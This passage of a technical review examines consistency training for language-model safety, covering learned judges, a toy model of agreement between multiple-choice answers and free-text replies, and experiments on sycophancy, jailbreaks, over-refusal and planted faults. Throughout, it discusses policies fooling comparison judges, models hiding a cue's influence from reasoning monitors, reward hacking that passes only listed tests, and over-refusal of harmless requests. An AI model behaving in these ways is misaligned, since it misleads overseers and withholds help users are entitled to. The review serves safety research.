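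The small reward-model term may also matter more than its weight suggests. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on about 1,000 chat prompts with a reward model raised AlpacaEval 2 from 4.3 to 34.8, more than half of the gain from 5,000 prompts. The effect at Baidu was probably much smaller, because Yin and colleagues started with a model that had little conversational ability and used the reward model's score at full weight rather than at a tenth. Training on the 1,000 reward-model prompts alone, at the same weight, would show how much the multiple-choice questions add.

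### Replacing the reward model with a reference answer

Jiang and colleagues removed the reward model from training altogether. A language model reads a good reference answer in advance, lists the points it makes and extracts a few keywords for each. During training, code looks for those keywords in the policy's reply. Let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords for point $m$ in the reference and $K_y^m$ the matching sequence in the reply. For a reference with $M$ points, the content reward is

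$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the longest series of keywords that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length is divided by that of the longer sequence, so repeating a keyword lowers the score. A language model also writes short programs beforehand to check length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the keyword score and the score from these programs.

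On Qwen2.5-3B-Base, training with this reward gave an average of 31.1 on the open-ended benchmarks, compared with 28.8 for the reward model. A run that combined this reward with a verifier, using 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 open requests, averaged 30.7 on the open-ended benchmarks and 51.9 on mathematics. Verifier training on 10,000 problems gave the same mathematics average.

The results depended heavily on the details of the rule. When the researchers counted only the share of keywords present, the policy wrote very long replies to include more of them, and the average fell to 17.8. The better rule still doesn't account for what a sentence means. If the reference for the traveller yields the keywords "clot" and "prescriber", a reply that tells her not to worry about a clot or trouble her prescriber contains both in the right order. This makes the rule riskier for medical advice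 than for the ordinary requests on which it did well.

### What a safety version would have to test

None of these experiments shows whether checkable training makes a model's writing safer. They measured general quality, largely with LLM judges, and Yin and colleagues note that their models received no safety training. Some of the Baidu training pairs may have touched on safety, since one example is about the claim that the 11 September 2001 attacks were an inside job. But none of the seven benchmarks tests safety. A preference for helpful, thorough replies could even make a model less safe when a request calls for a partial answer or a refusal.

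A direct test could use the same design on safety cases. One group of models would answer multiple-choice items such as the traveller's, and a verifier would check the answers. A second group would reply to the same cases as open requests, and a learned judge would score the replies. A third would choose between pairs of replies to those requests. All would start from the same instruction-tuned model, because a pretrained model can improve just by learning to finish its answers. The test would compare what the models write in response to new requests. *Fake Alignment* showed that fine-tuning on multiple-choice safety items raises multiple-choice scores, but this leaves open whether it also improves written replies.

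People with the relevant expertise would have to read a good share of those replies, because a judge with the same biases as the training signal would miss the failures that matter most. They would need to count needless refusals and missing warnings as well as dangerous advice. If training on multiple-choice letters shortens a model's replies, it could reduce dangerous text but also remove the explanation the traveller needs.

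The group that compares pairs would need two versions of the answer key, one with the original preference labels and one with labels that experts had corrected. If the model's writing became safer only with the corrected key, label quality would be the limiting factor, and a developer would gain more from paying pharmacists to review pairs than from converting more pairs into questions.

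## Why is it hard to make the two formats agree?

Training a model to answer multiple-choice questions better does not necessarily improve its free-text replies. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, tested this on general-knowledge questions rewritten in four formats. When they fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open-weight model, on the multiple-choice versions alone, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its accuracy on the open-ended versions stayed at about 26.6%. The alternative is to train with a consistency objective, which rewards the model when its two answers match. This is hard because the model gets the same reward whichever answer it changes, and because no simple rule can check whether a free-text reply matches an option.

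### What the objective rewards

A consistency objective across formats scores two outputs together. Let $c$ be the option that the policy picks in the multiple-choice version of a case, and $y$ the reply it writes to the open version. A consistency function $C(c,y)$ returns 0 if the reply acts on the chosen option and −1 if it does not. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe many kinds of consistency in this way. One of the training objectives they propose has the form

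$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(c,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary training objective. For the traveller, it would combine the verifier's reward for the letter with the learned judge's reward for the reply. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight on agreement.

The formula has to keep the ordinary objective because agreement alone is easy to reach. A model that always picks A and always writes a timetable for skipping doses is perfectly consistent. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) points out a similar loophole in asking a model whether its own answers are correct, since a model that always says yes never contradicts itself.

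The traveller never sees which letter the model picks, so picking B helps her only if the model's reply follows that choice. If its replies reliably matched its choices, its multiple-choice score would predict how it replies, and a test with an answer key could replace part of the free-text review, which takes much more work.

### Three ways to raise agreement

Suppose a policy picks the safe multiple-choice option in all ten cases but writes a safe reply in only six, so its formats agree 60% of the time. The developer hopes that the other four replies will become safe. But agreement also reaches 100% if the policy starts picking the unsafe option in those four cases. Measured agreement also reaches 100% if the policy keeps picking the safe option and rewords the four replies so that the comparison counts them as safe, even though they are still unsafe.

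An agreement score cannot separate these outcomes. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, so that the answers it was more likely to produce were also the ones it endorsed more strongly. On trivia questions, the correlation between likelihood and endorsement rose from 0.19 to 0.57. But the share of correct answers that the model endorsed fell from 64% to 40%, and it became much worse at producing them. Two Llama models lost little of their ability to produce answers, so such training risks this damage but doesn't always cause it.

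When the developer has an answer key, the verifier discourages the second outcome because every wrong letter loses reward. It doesn't stop the model from fooling the comparison, because the letters stay correct when that happens.

### Matching a reply to an option

Code can read the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but it cannot reliably tell which option a paragraph of advice follows. For that, the developer needs another learned judge, the comparison judge. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used one in a method that compares answers across formats. They gave GPT-4o-mini a question and two answers and asked whether the answers had the same core meaning, YES or NO. They used its verdicts only to filter training examples before fine-tuning, so the policy had little opportunity to adapt to the judge's mistakes. It would have far more if it were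 trained on those verdicts with reinforcement learning.

Pres and colleagues argue that comparing two responses is much easier than writing consistent ones, so language models can do the comparing. They also warn that a consistency score learned from human feedback would also be open to reward hacking, but they do not test this. The experiments on other learned judges make the warning plausible.

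The traveller's case shows how much the comparison judge would have to sort out.

| Reply to the traveller | Matching option | Safe to act on? |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep taking it, and ring your prescriber before Friday" | B | Yes |
| Asks which drug she takes and why, and tells her to keep taking it meanwhile | Partly B | Yes |
| Only asks which drug she takes and why | None | Gives no advice yet |
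| Says that it cannot discuss medication | None | Leaves out the warning |
| "Just skip the dose on the day you fly" | None, though close to A | No |
| Repeats option B, then adds a timetable in case the prescriber is busy | A and B | No |

A developer has to decide what $C$ returns when a reply matches no option. If it returns −1, the policy learns not to ask clarifying questions, although a pharmacist might well begin with one. If it returns 0, refusals to discuss medication and sufficiently vague replies never contradict B. Leaving unmatched replies out of the penalty has much the same effect. Pres and colleagues also warn that models can become overly conservative and so avoid contradiction trivially.

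The comparison judge could instead pass any reply that is a reasonable first step towards B. The clarifying question would then pass and the refusal would fail. But the judge would have to assess the quality of the whole reply, which is the task learned judges are unreliable at.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues avoided most of these cases by screening their questions. Four language models checked each question, which stayed in the set only if at least three agreed that it had a unique answer, did not depend on its options and allowed automatic grading. The traveller's question would probably have failed. Human annotators still found, in about 8% of their judgements, that a rewritten question had not preserved the intended answer. A consistency objective could penalise a model for answering both versions of such a question correctly.

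Code could replace the comparison judge by calculating the probability that the policy writes option B's exact words in reply to the open request. That calculation is reliable, but it covers only one fixed sentence. As the small Portuguese model showed, such a probability reveals little about what a model writes freely.

### A toy model of the compromise

A small invented model shows what happens when the two formats pull against each other. It describes no real training run. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy picks the safe option and $q$ the chance that it acts safely in an open reply. The verifier favours $p = 1$. The learned judge is biased and favours $q = 0.6$, because it gives some polished timetables high marks. Training minimises

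$$(p-1)^2 + b\,(q-0.6)^2 + \lambda\,(p-q)^2$$

where $b$ is the strength of the judge's pull relative to the verifier's and $\lambda$ is the weight on agreement. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$1-p = \lambda(p-q) = b\,(q-0.6)$$

The multiple-choice answer therefore loses $b$ times as much as the open reply gains. With $b = \lambda = 1$, $p$ falls from 1 to 0.87 while $q$ rises from 0.6 to 0.73. As $\lambda$ grows, both approach

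$$\frac{1+0.6\,b}{1+b}$$

which is the average of what the verifier and the judge favour, weighted by their strengths. The last column of the table covers a one-way anchor, in which training holds $p$ at 1 and adjusts only $q$.

| $b$ | $\lambda$ | $p$, both free | $q$, both free | $q$, with $p$ held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
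| 1 | Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Very large | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

When training can change the answers in both formats, the agreement term adds no information about what is safe. When $b = 1$, the average of $p$ and $q$ stays at 0.8 for every $\lambda$, so training only moves errors from one format to the other. When $b = 4$, a large $\lambda$ makes the formats agree almost perfectly at 0.68, but the multiple-choice answer goes from perfect to poor while the replies improve by only 0.08.

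A value of $b$ above 1 is plausible, because under GRPO the verifier's signal fades as the policy learns to answer its questions correctly, while the judge's signal may persist. The real balance would shift during training, which a constant $b$ does not capture.

The replies get safer in every row, and a developer who cares only about the replies might accept worse letters in exchange. That would be reasonable in this model, but only because the letters start out safer than the replies. If the replies started out safer, the same term would make them less safe.

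The result also depends on the squared gap. Suppose that $C$ instead compares one sampled letter with one sampled reply, each of them either safe or unsafe. The expected rate of agreement is then

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

This increases with $p$ as long as $q$ is above one half, so the agreement reward would lower the probability of the correct letter for a policy with $q = 0.4$ but not for one with $q = 0.6$. This reward pushes each format towards whatever the other does more than half the time.

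### Does holding the letter fixed solve the problem?

A one-way anchor looks like the obvious remedy. The developer treats the policy's letter as a fixed target, and the agreement term changes only the reply. In the toy model this gives

$$q = \frac{0.6\,b + \lambda}{b + \lambda}$$

which is 0.8 for $b = \lambda = 1$ and approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows. Pres and colleagues draw the relevant distinction between training a model's behaviour to match its descriptions and training its descriptions to match its behaviour. For a safety developer, the first is usually the aim, with the letter serving as a description of what someone should do.

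The anchor is most promising when a model recognises danger better than it avoids it. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *SDGO* that Qwen2.5-72B recognised all of a set of disguised harmful requests but resisted only 21% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite gap on sycophancy, scoring 0.75 in the open format and 0.42 on multiple choice. If the toy judge favoured the open score and the anchor were the multiple-choice score, equal weights would lower $q$ to 0.59.

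The developer could use only questions with an answer key and discard those the model gets wrong. But then the model's own choice adds nothing, because the comparison judge could check the reply directly against the text of option B. That direct check may still be worth doing, since judging is usually easier with a reference answer. The automatic scoring used by Liu, Zheng and colleagues agreed with human labels on 95% of 200 sampled responses. However, their questions had definite answers, and no model was being trained against those scores.

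Without a key, the anchor depends on the model choosing well. A policy might learn to pick the most cautious-sounding option, which is B in the traveller's question. Another traveller might ask whether she can take her usual dose at breakfast on the day of the flight, and the options might include "yes" and "take nothing until you have seen a doctor". The policy would pick the second, which sounds careful but would make her miss a dose. Even if its open reply was sensible before training, the anchor would pull it towards the worse advice.

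A correct letter can also be a poor guide to what the model should do. On the hazardous-knowledge questions Epifantsev and colleagues studied, the models chose a letter even for questions they usually refused in open form. Training open answers to match the correct letter would teach the model to write out the hazardous answer. The developer should want the formats to disagree on these questions, so the letter has to be valid as a guide, as well as reliable.

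Measuring the reply accurately matters just as much. Suppose the comparison judge accepts a share $h$ of the unsafe replies as matching B. The measured rate of safe replies becomes $q + h(1-q)$, which weakens the anchor's pull from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-h)^2$. With $b = \lambda = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the true rate $q$ reaches only 0.68 instead of 0.8, but the developer measures 0.84.

The policy might also learn to raise $h$. If it wrote every timetable so that the comparison judge accepted it, $h$ would be 1, and the policy could keep $q$ at the 0.6 that the biased judge rewards most while still appearing perfectly consistent. The total loss in the toy model would be zero, compared with a minimum of 0.08 when $p$ is held at 1 and consistency is measured accurately. Fooling the comparison judge is therefore the best available solution, and a larger $\lambda$ increases its advantage over safer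 writing. Whether a real policy would learn to do this probably depends on how often it already writes replies that fool the judge.

Such errors are harder to catch when the same model fills every role. In *SDGO*, the model's own verdicts on the request and the reply determine the reward, so one blind spot can affect both verdicts.

A developer also can't completely freeze one format while training the other, because both use the same weights. The loss in *RankAlign* acted only on the model's endorsements, but the model's ability to produce answers to trivia questions collapsed. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the model's answers to match its endorsements. The model got better at naming the category a thing belongs to and worse at answering trivia. A developer would therefore have to keep training the letter choices with the verifier while the agreement term changed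 the replies, and keep testing both.

### Is agreement still worth pursuing?

The best argument for consistency is that checking it requires no labels. A developer can give a model thousands of unlabelled cases in both formats and find those where its answers conflict. If the option it chooses and the reply it writes can't both be right, the developer knows there is a mistake, even before knowing whether the option, the reply or both are wrong.

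Agreement can also be evidence of correctness. Suppose the letter is safe in 80% of cases and the reply in 70%, and the errors are independent. The two agree in 62% of cases ($0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3$), and both are safe in about 90% of those. In one question-answering test, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the answers on which a model agreed with itself scored 10% higher than the others.

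This evidence weakens when the errors have a common cause. If every case with an unsafe letter also has an unsafe reply, the formats agree 90% of the time, but only 78% of the matching pairs are safe, slightly below the 80% for the letter alone. A sycophantic model could easily produce pairs that are both unsafe, because the same tendency to please the user affects both answers. In some of Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training made already sycophantic models worse, which they attribute to anchor answers that were often sycophantic.

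A developer can get much of the benefit without rewarding agreement. Pharmacists can review the cases where the letter and the reply conflict, decide which one is wrong, and correct it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues similarly used disagreement to choose which questions to rewrite in more formats. The comparison judge would still make mistakes, but the policy would not be learning from its verdicts. The review would miss cases where both answers are wrong in the same way, so the pharmacists would also need to read a random sample of the matching pairs.

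Training a model directly to agree across the two formats makes agreement less useful as a check on its answers. Before such training, a match between two separately produced answers is some evidence that both are right. Afterwards, the answers may match because training rewarded agreement, so the developer can no longer treat the match as independent support for either one.

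## What has consistency training achieved, and where has it failed?

Researchers have trained models to agree with themselves in several settings. Most often, they train a model to give the same answer to a question with a misleading cue as it gives without the cue. This has reduced sycophancy and made models much harder to jailbreak, though some models then refused more harmless requests. Another method rewards a model for refusing whatever it recognises as harmful. But when researchers applied consistency training to models with deliberately planted faults, it made some of those faults worse. None of these experiments trained a model's written replies to match its multiple-choice answers, so they apply to the traveller's case only by analogy.

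### Training a model to ignore a cue

Suppose one user asks whether it is safe to stop a blood thinner before a trip, and another asks the same thing but adds "I'm fairly sure it's fine". A sycophantic model may answer the first user correctly but agree with the second. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call the first version the clean prompt and the second the wrapped prompt, and they test two ways of making a model treat both alike.

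Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the model's text. The model first answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{clean}} \mid x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}), \qquad y_{\mathrm{clean}} \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

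where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. This is a one-way anchor, because the clean answer is a fixed piece of text. No judge scores the policy's output during training, so the policy has no judge to exploit.

BCT can only spread behaviour the model already has. The loss, averaged over many sampled answers, is lowest when the model responds to the wrapped prompt exactly as it originally responded to the clean one. If 10% of its clean answers were unsafe, BCT trains the model towards 10% on the wrapped prompt too, unless the developer removes the unsafe answers first.

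Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduce, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads the prompt. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_{\mathrm{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, and the clean activations stay fixed. The average covers every layer but only the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. The loss doesn't include the reply.

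A preliminary test suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed wrapped prompts. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied the activations at a single layer, it avoided sycophancy 65% of the time.

### Resisting the user's wrong answer

To train against sycophancy, the researchers took multiple-choice questions on science and reasoning and added a user's preference for a wrong option. They tested the models on MMLU questions with the same kind of preference added. For comparison, they ran DPO with the model's answer to the original question as the preferred reply and its answer to the question with the added preference as the rejected one. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer.

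| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both consistency methods improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, gained about 3 points from BCT, but its gain from ACT was not clearly distinguishable from chance. DPO made it much more sycophantic. Neither consistency method changed any model's accuracy on the unmodified questions by more than 2.5 points.

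The models learned from their own answers, and this mattered. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on unmodified questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

Training and testing both used multiple-choice questions, so the results do not show whether these models would also contradict a user in an open-ended reply.

### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

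For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues collected harmful requests that each model refused when asked directly but answered when the request was disguised. This gave 830 to 1,330 examples per model, and BCT used the model's own refusal as the target for each. They tested the trained models on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. The table covers the two largest of the newer models.

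| Model and training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| with BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| with ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| with DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
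| with BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| with ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| with DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. Every example in the training data ended in a refusal, so the model could lower its loss by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests with full answers would solve this, but they did not try it.

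ACT stopped fewer attacks but caused few extra refusals. Gemini's 8-point drop on XSTest with ACT could easily be due to chance, since that set has only 86 prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, decided whether each reply complied or refused. The researchers checked its verdicts on 184 deliberately difficult cases and agreed with 91% of those on unsafe replies, but only 79% of those on refusals of harmless requests. The over-refusal figures in the table are therefore less certain than the figures for unsafe replies. The judge did not check whether the answers to harmless requests were any good.

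Both methods assume that the cue is irrelevant. That is true of "I'm fairly sure it's fine", which shouldn't change the advice about a blood thinner. But if the traveller says "I don't want to bother my doctor", a good reply would give the same advice in a way that addresses that reluctance, whereas BCT would train the model to answer as if the traveller had never mentioned it. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, and say their tests for this were not exhaustive.

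### A model that hides the influence of a cue

BCT can make a model answer the clean and wrapped prompts alike without making it process them alike. In Gemma 3 4B, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart during BCT. A model might therefore learn to write as if the cue were absent while the cue still influences it.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that BCT can cause obfuscation, where the model stops mentioning a cue in its reasoning even if the cue still sways its answer. The answer to a clean prompt never mentions the cue, because the prompt doesn't contain one. Training the model to reproduce that answer therefore also trains it not to mention the cue. If the cue still sways the answer, a developer who monitors the reasoning loses a useful warning sign.

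Their alternative, rate matching, constrains only the behaviour that should stay the same. The policy writes $N$ responses to each version of a question. A classifier returns $T(x,y)=1$ if a response picks the suggested wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and $p_x$ is the share of responses to prompt $x$ that do so. Each response to the wrapped prompt then earns

$$r_i = -(p_x - p_{\mathrm{ref}})\,(T(x,y_i) - p_x)$$

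where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same share on the clean prompt. Suppose the policy picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the cue earns $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and one that does not earns $+0.14$. The reward ignores everything else in the response, so the policy loses nothing by writing that the user seems to favour a certain option.

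Imran and colleagues use these rewards in GRPO with its usual normalisation. If that includes dividing by the standard deviation, the size of the gap between the two rates cancels out. Chance differences between the samples would then keep changing the policy even when the rates nearly match.

They compared rate matching with BCT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. In the training cue, the user gave an argument for a wrong option and claimed to have read it somewhere. The test used this cue and five others on much harder questions. BCT trained on 2,048 examples and 2,048 ordinary instructions. Rate matching used only 64 questions but needed 128 responses to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 responses in all.

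BCT reduced the influence of the training cue more than rate matching did. On the five new cues, the two methods did about equally well for Llama, but only rate matching produced an average improvement for gpt-oss. BCT failed to do so mainly because of one cue, in which the model is shown a wrong answer as its own and then asked to explain its reasoning. BCT made gpt-oss more likely to defend that answer.

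The researchers then measured how often the model mentioned the cue on questions where adding it had switched the model to the suggested answer. BCT substantially reduced this rate in both models, on the training cue and on average across the new ones. Fine-tuning on pairs of identical clean prompts did not, so the reduction must come from the consistency objective. Rate matching caused no significant drop on any new cue, but it did reduce mentions of the training cue in gpt-oss, so it doesn't fully remove the problem.

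One weakness of the count is that training changes which questions it includes. If BCT mainly corrected the cases where the model openly discussed the cue, the rate of open discussion among the remaining cases would fall even if the model had not learned to hide anything. Imran and colleagues also acknowledge that some switches happen by chance, since they sampled only one answer to each version.

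Imran and colleagues suggest that rate matching could also enforce consistency across response formats. In the traveller example, training could make the rate of dangerous written replies match the rate at which the policy picks a dangerous option. Code could count the dangerous choices, as it could in these multiple-choice experiments, but a learned judge would have to count the dangerous replies, and the policy could again earn reward by fooling it.

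### Letting a model's judgement supervise its replies

Ding and colleagues came closest to making a model act on what it recognises. They started from a gap between recognising harmful requests and resisting them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, resisted only 21% of the disguised requests it recognised as harmful, and nearly all of the seven models they examined had such a gap. The test used 500 requests disguised by a single method, so the gap could be smaller for other disguises.

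SDGO has the model grade its own replies. Training takes three rounds of 2,000 prompts each, with a mixture of harmless, openly harmful and disguised harmful requests. The model writes eight replies to each prompt. It then reads the request with each reply and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is appropriate. These judgments determine the reward for GRPO.

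| Request judged | Reply judged | Reward if appropriate | Reward if inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The appropriateness verdict is meant to discourage needless refusals. Refusing a harmless request without good reason counts as inappropriate, so it should earn −0.5.

Ding and colleagues measured success by the safety gap, which is the share of harmful requests that the model either recognises but answers harmfully or fails to recognise but answers safely. They tested two models on 480 disguised requests, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful. For comparison, they tried adding a safety reminder to each prompt, adding an example of a refusal, and fine-tuning on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

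| Model and defence | Successful attacks | Safety gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 34% | 36% | 6% |
| Safety reminder | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| Example of a refusal | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning on Claude's replies | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| SDGO | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 81% | 68% | 2% |
| Safety reminder | 41% | 31% | 4% |
| Example of a refusal | 29% | 41% | 3% |
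| Fine-tuning on Claude's replies | 6% | 6% | 17% |
| SDGO | 0% | 1% | 6% |

Showing Llama an example of a refusal also stopped every attack, but it lowered the model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 88% to 33%. SDGO left general abilities roughly unchanged, as far as one can tell from samples of 100 questions. It also cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen from 51% to 3% in a second test with new harmful requests and some new disguises.

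The last column comes from 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. SDGO raised the refusal rate by four points in each model. Refusals were identified with a keyword list that included phrases such as "It's important to", which can easily appear in helpful answers. The list could also miss refusals that were worded differently.

Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 2,520 labelled examples of judging whether a request was harmful. This cut the attack success rate from 3% to 0% for the SDGO-trained Qwen, but only from 51% to 46% for the original Qwen. They conclude that SDGO had linked judgement to conduct, so that improving one improved the other. The drop from 3% to 0% is about nine replies out of 300, so it supports this conclusion only modestly.

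### Could the reward shift the model's judgement?

SDGO's harmful and harmless training requests came from separate datasets, but its reward depends only on the model's own verdicts, not on whether they are correct. Because a safe reply earns twice as much reward when the model judges the request harmful, training might encourage the model to classify harmless requests as harmful.

If the model gives the same verdict on a request for all eight replies, the higher reward makes no difference, because after GRPO's normalisation, rewards of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as +0.5 and −0.5. The higher reward matters only when the verdict on the request changes between replies, which can happen because the model judges the request and reply together.

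Suppose a user asks how to kill a computer process. Seven replies explain how, the model judges both the request and the reply safe, and each reply earns a reward of 0.5. The eighth reply refuses and describes the request as an attempt to sabotage a computer. If the model accepts this description, it may judge the request harmful and the refusal appropriate, which earns the refusal a reward of 1. The refusal then gets an advantage of +2.65, and each helpful reply gets −0.38. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, refusals that cited an invented rule persuaded their judge in much the same way.

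Training can also affect the verdicts through the model's weights, because the updated model judges the next round. The attack rates and the two parts of the safety gap together imply that Llama recognised about 72% of the disguised requests as harmful before training and about 100% after, while Qwen rose from about 75% to about 99%. This was an improvement, since every request in that test was harmful, but a model that called every request harmful would have scored just as well.

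Ding and colleagues do not report how often the trained models judged harmless requests to be harmful. The small rise in refusals suggests that training did not make this error much more common, but a model can misjudge a request and still answer it. A simple test would be to ask the original and trained models to classify the same harmless requests.

The higher reward has an advantage when a harmful reply misleads the model into judging both the request and the reply safe. That reply earns 0.5, less than the 1 for an appropriate refusal. A developer could prevent refusals from changing the verdict on the request by having a frozen copy of the model judge each request once, before it sees any reply. But if the request was correctly judged harmful, a harmful reply that passed as safe and appropriate would then earn as much as a refusal.

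### Starting from a faulty model

These methods depend on the model already behaving well, either on clean prompts or in its judgements. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 faulty models, each with one of four faults. They used several random seeds for the smaller models.

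Some of the models learned reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the listed tests. Others learned to give risky financial advice, which can lead to emergent misalignment (harmful behaviour on unrelated questions). A third group learned a spurious correlation between the word "ambiance" and positive restaurant reviews. To produce sycophancy, the researchers used about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. At test time, the user's answers were wrong.

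They then applied seven consistency methods. Two were BCT and ACT. The other five had the faulty model write new answers, then fine-tuned it on a selected or revised set of those answers. These included one that picked the answer the model gave the highest average probability, one that used a separate ranking model to choose among answers produced in different ways, one that had the model revise a draft, and one that had it score its own answer.

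The remaining method was the filter that used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers across formats. The model answered each question directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and as structured data. The direct answer stayed in the training set only if it matched at least one of the other two. None of these formats was multiple-choice, so the filter resembles the comparison in the traveller's case but does not test that comparison.

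| Fault | Runs that reduced it, all methods | Average change in points, format filter | Average change in points, BCT | Average change in points, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −2.0 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.4 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +2.5 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy worse in about three quarters of the runs. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle, because the model hacks in a different way each time, whereas agreeing with the user is a stable habit. As evidence, they compared an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model and found that the answers diverged about ten times more on reward hacking than on sycophancy. Differences between two models are only indirect evidence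 of how stable either one is.

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani got the opposite result, which they attribute to the clean answers often being sycophantic already. That explanation is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't fully fit the example they print, where the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with.

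Damage to the models may partly explain these results. Models trained with BCT and ACT averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% for the other five methods. A model that can no longer do the arithmetic cannot easily correct the user, and may also be too impaired to hack a test. The paper's averages by base model do not fit these figures, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The paper's appendix describes a version of BCT that matches token probabilities at the end of the two prompts, whereas Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned on complete answers.

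### When does choosing by score make a fault worse?

Africa and Mani prove a result about methods that generate $k$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, then

$$P(\text{chosen answer is faulty}) \;\geq\; P(\text{random answer is faulty})$$

and generating more candidates can never lower the left side. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the inequality reverses. The proof rests on the fact that extra candidates can only raise the top score. The probability that the chosen answer is faulty is the average of $\eta$ at that top score, so it moves in the same direction as $\eta$.

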